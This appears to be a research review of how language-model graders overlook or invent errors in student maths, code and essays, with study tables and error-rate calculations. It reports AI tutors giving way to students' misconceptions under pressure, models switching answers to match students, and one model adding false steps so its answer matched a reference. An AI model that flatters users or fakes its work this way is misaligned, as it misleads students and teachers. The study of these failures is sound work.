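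The circuit-analysis study allows a cleaner comparison because the experts' transcripts were meant to include everything on the page. GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert graders on whether a solution contained any mistake in 89.5% of cases when it used these transcripts, and in 87.9% when it used transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the six models. Using the experts' transcripts therefore removed only a small part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues do not say how much of the rest came from missed errors and how much from over-reporting.

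### Checking typed solutions

A grader checking typed solutions has no handwriting to misread. In an early test, *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) asked language models to check typed solutions to school word problems. The faulty solutions were GPT-3.5's most common wrong solutions from 50 attempts at each problem, and teachers marked the first wrong step in each. The researchers balanced these with correct solutions and reported separate F1 scores for recognising correct and faulty solutions.

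When half the solutions are faulty, the two F1 scores depend only on the over-reporting rate F and the miss rate M:

F1 on sound work = 2(1 − F) / (2 − F + M)

F1 on faulty work = 2(1 − M) / (2 − M + F)

Solving these equations gives the approximate rates in the last two columns below.

| Model | F1, sound work | F1, faulty work | Over-reporting rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 23% | 57% |
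| GPT-3.5, with reference solution | 0.97 | 0.97 | under 7% | under 7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.38 | 8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B, with reference solution | 0.78 | 0.59 | under 1% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 9% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B, with reference solution | 0.90 | 0.87 | under 3% | 20–24% |
| Llama 2 7B, further trained | 0.89 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, further trained, with reference solution | 0.81 | 0.80 | – | – |

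The rows for Llama 2 7B, which the researchers trained further on their own data, have no rates because the model's scores of 0.89 and 0.67 cannot both come from a balanced set.

Without a reference solution, the other three models missed more than half of the faulty solutions but flagged far fewer of the sound ones. A reference solution reduced both kinds of mistake, but Llama 2 70B still missed 58% of the faulty solutions. Comparing the final answers would probably have exposed most of them.

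All these models are now obsolete, and the "student" solutions also came from a language model, GPT-3.5. Its most common wrong solution may be more fluent than a child's, and another language model may be unusually likely to accept it. The results show that graders can overlook errors even when there is no handwriting to read, but not how often current models do so.

Locating an error is harder than detecting that there is one. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in faulty solutions. Some solutions were to the school problems from Daheim and colleagues, and others were to more advanced problems and averaged about 13 steps. The models received either no reference solution, the reference solution, or a corrected version of the student's solution. Each model wrote this corrected version from the reference solution,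 changing as little of the student's method as possible.

The table gives the percentage of solutions in which four of the models found the exact step.

| Model | School: no reference | School: reference | School: corrected version | Advanced: no reference | Advanced: reference | Advanced: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | – | – | 10 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 65 | 39 | 44 | 49 |
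| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 62 | 65 | 24 | 40 | 48 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 21 |

Even with the reference solution, the best model, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, missed the exact step where the student went wrong in more than a third of the school problems and half of the advanced ones. A reference solution is hard to use when the student took a different route. In one example, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference solution took three steps and had no unknown. The corrected version of the student's solution follows the student's route, so it is easier to compare line by line.

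Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on the school problems when it had more help. Srivatsa and colleagues found that it often left the student's first mistake in its corrected version, then added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one case, it could solve the step it had failed to correct. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate an error in someone else's solution.

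These scores are not miss rates, because every solution in the test contained an error, and a model that flagged the wrong step would still have been right to reject the solution as a whole.

The models tended to locate misunderstandings of the question later than they occurred, but showed no such tendency for calculation slips. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a likely reason. When a checker reads a solution in order, a wrong step may look plausible until its consequences appear. Suppose one rope is 3 metres shorter than another, and a student adds 3 metres instead of subtracting. If the arithmetic is correct from then on, each line follows from the one before, and a checker that never returns to the question may find nothing wrong.

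A more recent study appears to show much worse performance. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 assess solutions to 800 school and advanced problems. The models recognised 73% to 97% of the error-free solutions as correct, but identified the first wrong step in only 5% to 10% of the faulty ones.

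The low figures are probably due to how the steps were numbered. The answer key counts from zero, so the third step is "step 2". In one of the paper's examples, a solution gives the wrong signs for sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 identified this mistake and placed it in step 3, but the key lists it as step 2, so the answer was marked wrong. If the models usually counted from one, most of their correct answers would have been marked wrong too. The paper also reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the advanced problems, which is implausibly low and suggests a fault in the scoring there as well.

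Zhang and colleagues also report that the models were better at assessing solutions to problems they could solve themselves, which seems to contradict Srivatsa and colleagues. However, Zhang's comparison combines sound and faulty solutions. The models scored far higher on sound solutions, so the same pattern would appear if easy problems had more sound solutions.

Vals AI's ranking is a better guide to current models, and all ten leading models in it leaned towards overlooking errors. However, the test used handwriting, so it doesn't measure how well models check text separately from how well they read handwriting.

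### Agreeing with the student

A model may also overlook an error because it adopts the student's view. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It may come from training on human preferences, which can reward agreeable replies.

In *Check My Work?* (2025), Arvin tested five models on exam questions from many subjects, and a simulated student sometimes suggested an answer. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the student mentioned the right answer, and much less likely when the student mentioned a wrong one. Most of the effect came from models changing their answer to match the student's.

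In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) simulated dialogues in which a student states a misconception, an AI tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The student might appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), ask not to be told they are wrong, or defend the misconception with terms too advanced for an introductory course. The tutors were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the misconceptions came from six subjects, including mathematics and physics.

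Both tutors endorsed or blurred over the misconception in about 14% of their replies to this pressure, but they gave way to different kinds.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced advanced terms | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Claude did not consistently agree more often with more assertive students. On misplaced advanced terms, it gave in 27% of the time when the student sounded unsure, but only 12% to 14% of the time when the student sounded more confident.

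The same two models also judged the replies, but applied different standards for what counted as giving way. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies and 5.3% of Claude's, while Claude flagged about 14% of each model's replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 disagreements themselves and decided that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. GPT-5.2 had therefore overlooked hundreds of faulty replies, perhaps because they were warm and carefully hedged.

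Even the 14% figure may be too low. In a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed, the researchers found 10 in which the tutor had given way. If that share holds for all the replies both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

The study does not show how much of this the pressure caused, because the judges labelled only the tutor's second reply. A tutor that accepted the misconception from the start would count the same as one that accepted it only under pressure. The dialogues also came from models and templates rather than real students.

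Neither study asked a model to mark a finished piece of work. An exam answer gives the grader the student's conclusion, much like the suggestions in Arvin's experiment, but students rarely plead or argue in one. The closest parallel to the tutoring dialogues is a student disputing a mark. If an automated grader handles the appeal and gives way as often as these tutors did, it will sometimes accept an error it had correctly flagged.

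## Why graders report errors that are not there

A grader may report an error that isn't there because it misread the page, as when o4-mini mistook an axis for a third electron. But graders also report such errors in typed work. Most of the detailed evidence concerns computer programs, because researchers can run a program to find out whether it works.

### Studies of beginners' programs

In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a set of 150 programs that students on a Finnish online course had asked for help with. The model identified at least one real problem in 82% of the programs and reported a nonexistent problem in 48%. One student's program, meant to print a list in reverse, started one position past the end of the list. GPT-3.5 pointed this out, but also told the student to remove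 an extra closing brace that was not there. All 150 programs contained a real fault, so the 48% is not an over-reporting rate.

In *AI-enhanced Auto-correction of Programming Exercises*, Azaiz, Deckarm and Strickroth (2023) had GPT-3.5 assess 49 Java programs by first-year students in Munich, three times each. The model reported an error in 30 of its 69 assessments of correct programs and found none in 9 of its 78 assessments of faulty programs, an over-reporting rate of 43% and a miss rate of 12%.

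One task was to print the odd numbers from 1 to 10. A student wrote a loop that ran while i was less than 6 and printed 2i − 1, which correctly gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. GPT-3.5 suggested running the loop until i reached 10, which would have printed every odd number up to 19. In a more usual solution, the program prints i itself, and i does run up to 10. The model may have compared the line with that solution instead of working out what the student's loop did. A model that relies on the usual answer can miss errors in faulty work, and it may also report errors in work that is correct but unusual.

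Azaiz and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to "find all kinds of errors, including logical ones", and suspected that this wording encouraged it to report errors that were not there. Even with this instruction, the model overlooked a simple error. The task required the program to print "Boom!" at the end, and GPT-3.5 never pointed out when a student had written "BOOM" or "boom" instead.

In *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo programs from the same course with the same instruction. It still flagged 32% of the correct solutions to the odd-number task, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5. In one reply, it listed starting the count at 0 as a "Logical error" but acknowledged that the program's output would be the same.

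More recent AI feedback also reports errors that are not there. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students rated 31 AI-written messages "Poor". In 12 of them, the model objected to code that followed the course's own examples. In another 7, it found nothing wrong with a program that failed its tests. Few students rated messages, so these counts do not give an error rate.

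### The same code under three prompts

The Munich researchers tried other prompt wordings informally and saw little difference, but Jin and Chen varied the prompt systematically and found large differences. They used more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a written description, a correct Python function and a buggy version of it. The code is not student work, and many of the bugs were introduced deliberately.

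Five models judged every function without running it. With the shortest prompt, they only had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. With another, they also had to explain their answer briefly. With the longest, they had to give a verdict first and then, if it was no, explain why and write a corrected program.

The table shows the results on HumanEval's 164 tasks. Each cell gives the over-reporting rate followed by the miss rate.

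| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

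Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions, so longer prompts are not the only cause of over-reporting. But they could make it much worse: with the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct functions instead of 43, though it also caught the 4 buggy ones it had missed. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451 out of 513, while its misses fell from 19 to nearly none.

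Jin and Chen conclude that asking models for explanations and repairs makes them reject more correct code. Their evidence is clearer for repairs. Across five models and three benchmarks, the over-reporting rate was higher with the longest prompt than with the shortest in all 15 comparisons. Asking for an explanation alone raised the rate in eight, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. Mistral's rate fell on all three benchmarks, and its miss rate on HumanEval more than doubled.

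The prompts asked for the verdict first, and a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the explanation could not influence the verdict, but the request for one could. The middle prompt asked for an explanation whatever the verdict. The longest prompt asked for further work only after a "no", which may have suggested that a "no" was expected, much as "What errors does the student make?" presupposes an error. Jin and Chen did not test this directly, but they note that a longer prompt may signal a stricter standard, such as good programming practice, that the task does not require.

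The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which used only correct code. GPT-4o rejected 48%, 78% and 89% of the HumanEval solutions under the three kinds of prompt. These rates are 16 to 21 percentage points higher than those in the later study, for a model with the same name on the same benchmark.

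The earlier study also tested prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. One told the model to describe what the task required and what the code did, then compare the two. GPT-4o's over-reporting rate on HumanEval fell from 48% to 15%. Another told the model to list the requirements and check them one by one, which reduced the rate on HumanEval to 28% but raised it on MBPP from 36% to 52%. The test included no buggy code, so it can't show whether either prompt improved GPT-4o's judgement or just made it accept more programs.

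### How far the threshold moved

The later study included buggy code, so its rates also give values for discrimination (d′) and threshold (c). A lower c means the grader flags errors more readily.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the shortest prompt, z(0.9756) = 1.97 and z(0.262) = −0.64, so d′ is about 2.61 and c is about −0.67. With the longest prompt, z(0.9939) = 2.51 and z(0.360) = −0.36, so d′ is 2.86 and c is −1.07. The table gives the same calculation for the other models on HumanEval.

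| Model | d′, verdict only | d′, with repair | c, verdict only | c, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.61 | 2.86 | −0.67 | −1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.67 | −1.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.03 | 2.01 | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.86 | 1.69 | −0.57 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.57 | −1.27 |

All five thresholds fell, and only Claude's discrimination rose. That rise depends on a single function. Claude missed one of the 164 buggy functions (0.61%), and if it had missed two, its d′ would have been 2.61, the same as before. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again for another part of the study, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct functions and missed 1.9% of the buggy ones, for a d′ of 2.17 and a c of −0.99. The threshold was similar in both runs, but the apparent gain in discrimination disappeared.

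GPT-4o's values with the longest prompt are also uncertain, because it missed no buggy functions and the calculation uses half a miss in place of zero. Still, when asked for a repair, the models mostly flagged more of both correct and buggy code, and nothing in these figures suggests that the request helped them tell the two apart.

### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by the main reason given. Four kinds of reason accounted for 87% of the explanations. The examples here are invented and apply each kind of reason to schoolwork.

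| Claimed reason | Share | Example of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | A student solves 3(x − 2) = 12 by dividing both sides by 3 and correctly finds x = 6. The grader calls the method invalid but cannot point to a line that is false. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The task asks for the area of a 5 cm by 3 cm rectangle. The student writes 15 cm², and the grader deducts a point because the formula is missing, although neither the task nor the rubric asks for it. |
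| Boundary error | 13.2% | The task asks which whole numbers satisfy 2 < x ≤ 5. The student answers 3, 4 and 5, and the grader claims that 5 does not belong. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The task asks the student to round 347 to the nearest ten. The student writes 350, and the grader, rounding to the nearest hundred, expects 300. |

Complaints about style or efficiency were comparatively rare, so the false reports did not come mainly from preferences about how code should be written. The largest category, "logic error", was also the least informative, because these reports often made a general claim that the method was wrong without giving an input for which the program would fail.

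Since the model gave its verdict first, these reasons may be justifications it produced afterwards, not the causes of the rejection. Some explanations did not support the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own replies, and in 93% of them the model had rejected code that its explanation described as satisfactory. In most of Gemini's 147 contradictions, the model instead answered "yes" and then listed defects. A teacher could recheck deductions that appear beside a favourable comment.

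Newer models can over-report for a different reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to check university-level proofs written by other models. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Some of these objections may have been accurate, such as that a proof skipped a routine step, but they did not justify rejecting the proof. A student could lose marks in the same way for leaving out an obvious line of algebra.

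### Vague task statements

Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the requirements models seem to invent may be reasonable readings of a vague task. They count a program as correct if it is the benchmark's reference solution, but a task description may allow several behaviours, and the reference solution implements only one of them.

In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), reviewers of translated MBPP tasks found one that asks for a function "to count the most common words in a dictionary". The expected answer contains only the four most common words, but the description does not mention that limit, so a grader has some reason to reject a program that stops at four.

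HumanEval has similar gaps. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but does not specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translated this task into two formal languages. The favoured reading required the answer "true" for an empty word in one language and "false" in the other. For another HumanEval task, *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) reports that GPT-4o found a correct solution only after the researchers completed the description.

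Vague task descriptions probably explain some of the difference between benchmarks. With the shortest prompt, all five models rejected correct code more often on MBPP than on HumanEval, and Claude's rate was 59% on MBPP compared with 26% on HumanEval. MBPP is the largest of the three benchmarks and accounts for roughly three quarters of the false rejections that came with explanations. The shares in the table of reasons therefore mostly describe MBPP, and "added requirement" might be less common with clearer tasks.

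But vague task descriptions cannot explain all the false reports. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites unclear tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Twenty tasks were classified as ambiguous by all the models in that experiment. Even if all 20 were in HumanEval, they would account for fewer than half of the 43 correct functions that GPT-4o rejected with the shortest prompt. Other tasks may be unclear in less obvious ways, so the comparison is rough.

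A model can also misread a clear description. In a HumanEval task about sentences that start with the word "I", GPT-4o wrote a program that looked for the letter "I". A grader with the same misunderstanding would reject a correct program for not counting a sentence that begins with "It".

The strongest evidence against vague task descriptions as the whole explanation is that GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval rose from 43 to 120 when the prompt changed but the task descriptions did not. But the two causes could reinforce each other, since a demanding prompt may lead a model to treat every gap in a description as a possible fault.

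Precise questions can lead models to overlook errors more often than they report false ones. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on whether programs had specified properties, such as always finishing. In 1,069 of their 1,217 wrong answers, the models overlooked a violation, and in the other 148 they reported one that did not exist. These are counts, not rates, so they partly depend on how many programs violated the property. Still, a model has less room to add requirements when asked about one exact property than when asked whether a program is satisfactory. The models most often missed a violation because they did not consider the input or path through the program that led to it.

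### What training rewards

Training can also make a model too ready to find fault. Kong and colleagues trained a model to check proofs and tested it on 94 held-out proofs. At one stage, it rejected 33.9% of the valid proofs and passed 27.9% of the invalid ones. They then added difficult, expert-marked examples to the training data, most of them invalid. The over-reporting rate rose to 43.2% and the miss rate fell to 20.2%. This was almost purely a change in the model's threshold for rejecting a proof, since d′, which measures how well it distinguishes valid proofs from invalid ones, stayed at about 1.0.

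Next, they had models use the experts' suggestions to repair faulty proofs, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that had passed a further check. The over-reporting rate fell to 18.6%, and the miss rate rose only slightly, to 23.0%, so d′ increased to about 1.6. A company that trained a grader mainly on student mistakes could have the same problem, and might avoid it by including more correct answers.

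The way a developer scores the model during training matters too. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof checker to give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward for the score was

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the checker's score and s is the expert's. Suppose an expert gives a flawed proof 0.5. A checker that also gives 0.5 receives the full reward, even if it describes an imaginary error and misses the real one. With a perfect proof, an imaginary error that lowers the score to 0.5 halves the reward. This kind of training therefore discourages false errors in sound work but not in faulty work, where a teacher who looks only at marks would not notice them.

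### Testing the proposed correction

A grader that reports an error can usually propose a correction, which the teacher can check. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. When a model rejects a program and supplies a repaired version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

- If both versions pass and behave identically, the repair was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
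- If the original passes and the repair fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that does not settle the matter, the rejection stands.

With the longest prompt, the filter reduced average over-reporting across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. GPT-4o's over-reporting rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its miss rate rose from zero to 1.8%. Most of the other miss rates also rose slightly, but Gemini's fell on two benchmarks. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it cannot lower a miss rate, and some of the small changes must be chance variation between runs.

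The filter is less useful than these figures suggest, because it relies on the benchmark's own tests. A reference solution should pass those tests, so a teacher who had them could run the student's program against them and ignore the model's verdict. The remaining false rejections probably came from GPT-4o's extra tests, which can also contain invented requirements, or from replies without a usable repair. The method would be more valuable where no tests exist, but Jin and Chen did not measure how well it works with generated tests alone.

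Checks that do not depend on ready-made tests can also reduce false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses a language model to prepare suspect code for a conventional program analyser, which then checks whether the reported bug is possible. With GPT-5.5, this removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs, raising the share of true warnings from 20% to about 41%.

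In mathematics, the grader could write its corrected version of the student's line, and an ordinary program could compare it with the original. The grader that rejected 0.25∠−90° as a Fourier coefficient had already written that it equals −j/4. A program that converted both to the same form would have found no difference and could have withdrawn the flag. For algebraic expressions, the program could substitute several values of x into both versions and compare the results. This would catch false flags on equivalent forms, but not help with essays or with complaints that the student should have shown more working.

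### Asking a second model whether the error exists

When a reported error can't be checked by running code or doing a calculation, another model can review the report. Several systems for checking mathematical proofs work this way. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a checker that rarely misses critical errors but sometimes objects to a missing justification for a nearly trivial statement. A review step removes mistaken objections.

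Shao and colleagues trained a second model to review the checker's reports. Experts first rated the reports on whether the errors existed and justified the score. The second model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers multiplied the checker's reward by the predicted rating, so reporting an imaginary error reduced the reward even when the score was right. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar review for producing training examples, which uses a prompt to check "whether this defect actually exists" for each reported defect.

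The average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained equally accurate. But the second model supplied both the training signal and the quality ratings, so the checker may partly have learned to write reports that that model rated highly. Kong and colleagues used a similar reward and compared the verdicts with experts' labels. The miss rate fell from 32.7% when only the verdict was rewarded to 27.9%, but over-reporting barely changed, from 34.5% to 33.9%. Rewarding accurate explanations may therefore improve the comments on faulty work more than it helps students whose work is correct.

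A school could use a second model to check the errors a grader reports, without having to train one. The grader would report a specific error, such as "line 3: wrong sign", and the second model would receive that one report with the student's work, the task and the rubric. The second model would have to quote the line and show why it is wrong, or name the rubric entry that the student failed to meet. If it could do neither, the system would drop the report or send it to a teacher.

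Such a review can only remove flags, so reducing over-reporting this way risks more misses. Grader A from earlier flags 190 of 200 faulty answers and 120 of 800 sound ones. Suppose a second model removes 70% of the false flags but also 10% of the true ones. The over-reporting rate falls from 15% to 4.5%, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. Raising A's threshold to reach the same over-reporting rate would give a miss rate of about 16%, so the second model would add very little. If it removed only 2% of the true flags, the miss rate would be about 7%. This better result is more likely if the second model does not share the first one's misunderstandings. To find out how many true flags the second model removes, a school would need teachers to check a sample of flags.

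## How the tendency differs between model families and versions

Graders can be compared fairly only on the same student work, because accuracy and severity both change with the share of faulty answers. Several 2026 studies gave identical work to models from different developers, or to successive versions of one model. Most measured only severity, but one study of short science answers also gives enough detail to calculate over-reporting and miss rates.

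### Both error rates on the same answers

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen (the Chinese name for Qwen) score 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection. They do not name the model versions. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, such as whether the answer covered the required concepts and whether it contradicted the reference answer. Each model scored every answer three times, and an average of 3 or more counted as "correct". The collection's gold labels treat a partly correct answer as incorrect.

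"Positive" means "correct" in this study, so a false positive is an overlooked error and a false negative is an over-report. The recall figures confirm this and can be used to work out the size of each group. GPT's recall of 0.692 and its 77 false negatives fit a total of 250 correct answers, of which it accepted 173. The other 746 answers were incorrect.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected (of 250) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 746) | Over-reporting rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
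|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 30.8% | 10.3% | 1.76 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 86 | 29.2% | 11.5% | 1.75 | −0.33 |
| Qianwen | 125 | 44 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 1.56 | −0.78 |
| Average of the three | 103 | 53 | 41.2% | 7.1% | 1.69 | −0.62 |

In Zhao and Li's study, GPT was three times as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept an incorrect one, and DeepSeek about two and a half times as likely. Qianwen rejected half of the correct answers. Only a quarter of the answers were correct, so the models had far fewer chances to over-report errors than to overlook them. As a result, GPT's error counts look balanced, which is how Zhao and Li describe them, and DeepSeek's look slightly lenient.

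The cutoff explains part of this. With a cutoff of 2.5 instead of 3, Qianwen's over-reporting rate falls to 21.2% and its miss rate rises to 19.8%, so the two rates are nearly equal. The study shows that Qianwen is stricter than the other two models when all three use the same cutoff, but it doesn't show that Qianwen would be strict in a school that chose a different cutoff.

### Why averaging models may not help

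Averaging several models' scores reduces random errors, but it keeps any lean that the models share. If K models have average leans of b₁, b₂ and so on up to b_K, the lean of their average is

b = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K) / K

The average tendency across models is zero only if generous and harsh models happen to balance. On the science answers, all three models rejected correct work more often than they accepted incorrect work, so their average was harsh too.

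The average also made 156 mistakes in total, two more than GPT alone. All three models scored the same 89 answers on the wrong side of the cutoff, so their average did too. The published counts imply that exactly two models were wrong about another 60 answers. A majority vote would therefore have made 149 mistakes, only five fewer than GPT.

### Harsh on average, generous on hard items

*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared marks from six openly available models against those from teaching assistants. In a first-year software design exam, 92 students drew a class diagram for an electricity supplier. A class diagram shows the kinds of things a program must track, such as charging stations and charging ports, and how they are connected. Three assistants divided up the diagrams and gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of 40 criteria. The models then marked the same diagrams with the same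 rubric and explained each mark.

Most of the models gave lower marks than the assistants. The table shows the average differences the paper reports for four of them, and what each would add up to over the whole exam question.

| Model | Average difference per criterion | Difference over 40 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | −0.087 | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.067 | −2.7 points |
| GLM 4.7 | −0.045 | −1.8 points |
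| Gemma3-27B | −0.007 | −0.3 points |

Qwen3-80B set 5.6 marks below the assistants' for every one it set above. Gemma3-27B was generous on the hardest criteria and slightly harsh elsewhere, so its near-zero average makes it seem almost neutral. On one hard criterion, which required following a chain of connected items through the diagram, it agreed with the assistants only 46.7% of the time because it awarded points they had withheld. Qwen3-80B and Mistral-24B were harsh on the hardest criteria, marking as much as 0.25 points too low on average. GLM 4.7 stayed within 0.011 points of the assistants on one of these criteria and had the highest overall agreement, at 88.6%.

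These figures measure severity, so they do not separate invented faults from excessive deductions. There is also some doubt about the models' shared harshness, because only one assistant marked each diagram, and the assistants looked at the picture while the models read a description that a program had extracted from the drawing file. If the program lost a label, a model could fairly mark it as missing. But all six models read the same descriptions, so this can't explain the differences between them.

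### Essays and the pull towards the middle

Essay marks are harder to interpret as error rates, because an essay rarely has one definite fault that a grader either finds or misses. Still, the older results seemed to show clearly that models marked more harshly than people. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama both gave American school essays lower marks than human raters did, and that GPT-3.5 was the harsher of the two.

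Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested three generations of GPT (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) and three of Llama (Llama 2, 3 and 4). They used 3,352 school essays from the same public collection, ASAP, where two people had rated each essay, and 1,917 essays by university students learning English, which one expert had marked. Each model received the question, the rubric and the essay.

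The direction depended on the essay as well as the model. The models gave higher marks than the human raters to short essays with thin arguments, often noting that the student had at least addressed the question, and lower marks to longer, well-developed essays with small slips in spelling or grammar. The first tendency resembles overlooking, since the model gives little weight to a real weakness. The second is not strictly over-reporting, because the slips were usually real and the raters had decided that they did not matter much. Mathew and colleagues reached this explanation by reading essays with large disagreements, so it is less certain than the differences in marks.

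Newer versions were sometimes further from the human marks than older ones. On one ASAP task, the average error was 20% of the scale for Llama 2, 25% for Llama 3 and 37% for Llama 4. GPT's error on the same task fell from 56% to 26% and then 24%, but on the learners' essays GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5 mini. The direction of the errors also changed between Llama versions. Llama 2 marked most of the learners' essays too high, while Llama 3 and Llama 4 marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

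Two British studies found the same narrowing of marks in later models. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays. A single academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. According to the paper's statistical model, the AI would mark an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points higher and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 points lower, leaving the two about a point apart.

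OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led at the University of Cambridge, covers 761 psychology essays from three universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all raised low marks and lowered high ones. On average, their marks matched the human marks somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt, some of which explicitly told the models to counteract this tendency, but it remained even with the best prompt for each model. Combining the three models did not remove it either, because they agreed with one another more closely than their combined marks agreed with the human markers.

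A grader of this kind can look harsh in one class and generous in another. Suppose it turns a human mark y into

ŷ = k + s(y − k)

where k is the mark on which the grader and the humans agree, and s is the share of the original spread that it keeps. Its severity in a class with an average human mark of ȳ is then (1 − s)(k − ȳ). With k = 60 and s = 0.6, the grader would mark a class averaging 70 four points too low and a class averaging 50 four points too high.

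Some of the narrowing is a statistical illusion, though. An essay that one person marks exceptionally high has probably had some luck, and a second person would on average mark it lower. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for this on four sets of ASAP essays, grouping them by one rater's marks and comparing the models with the other rater. The narrowing clearly remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of human marks, which makes the illusion stronger, but luck is unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points shrinking to one.

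### From one version to the next

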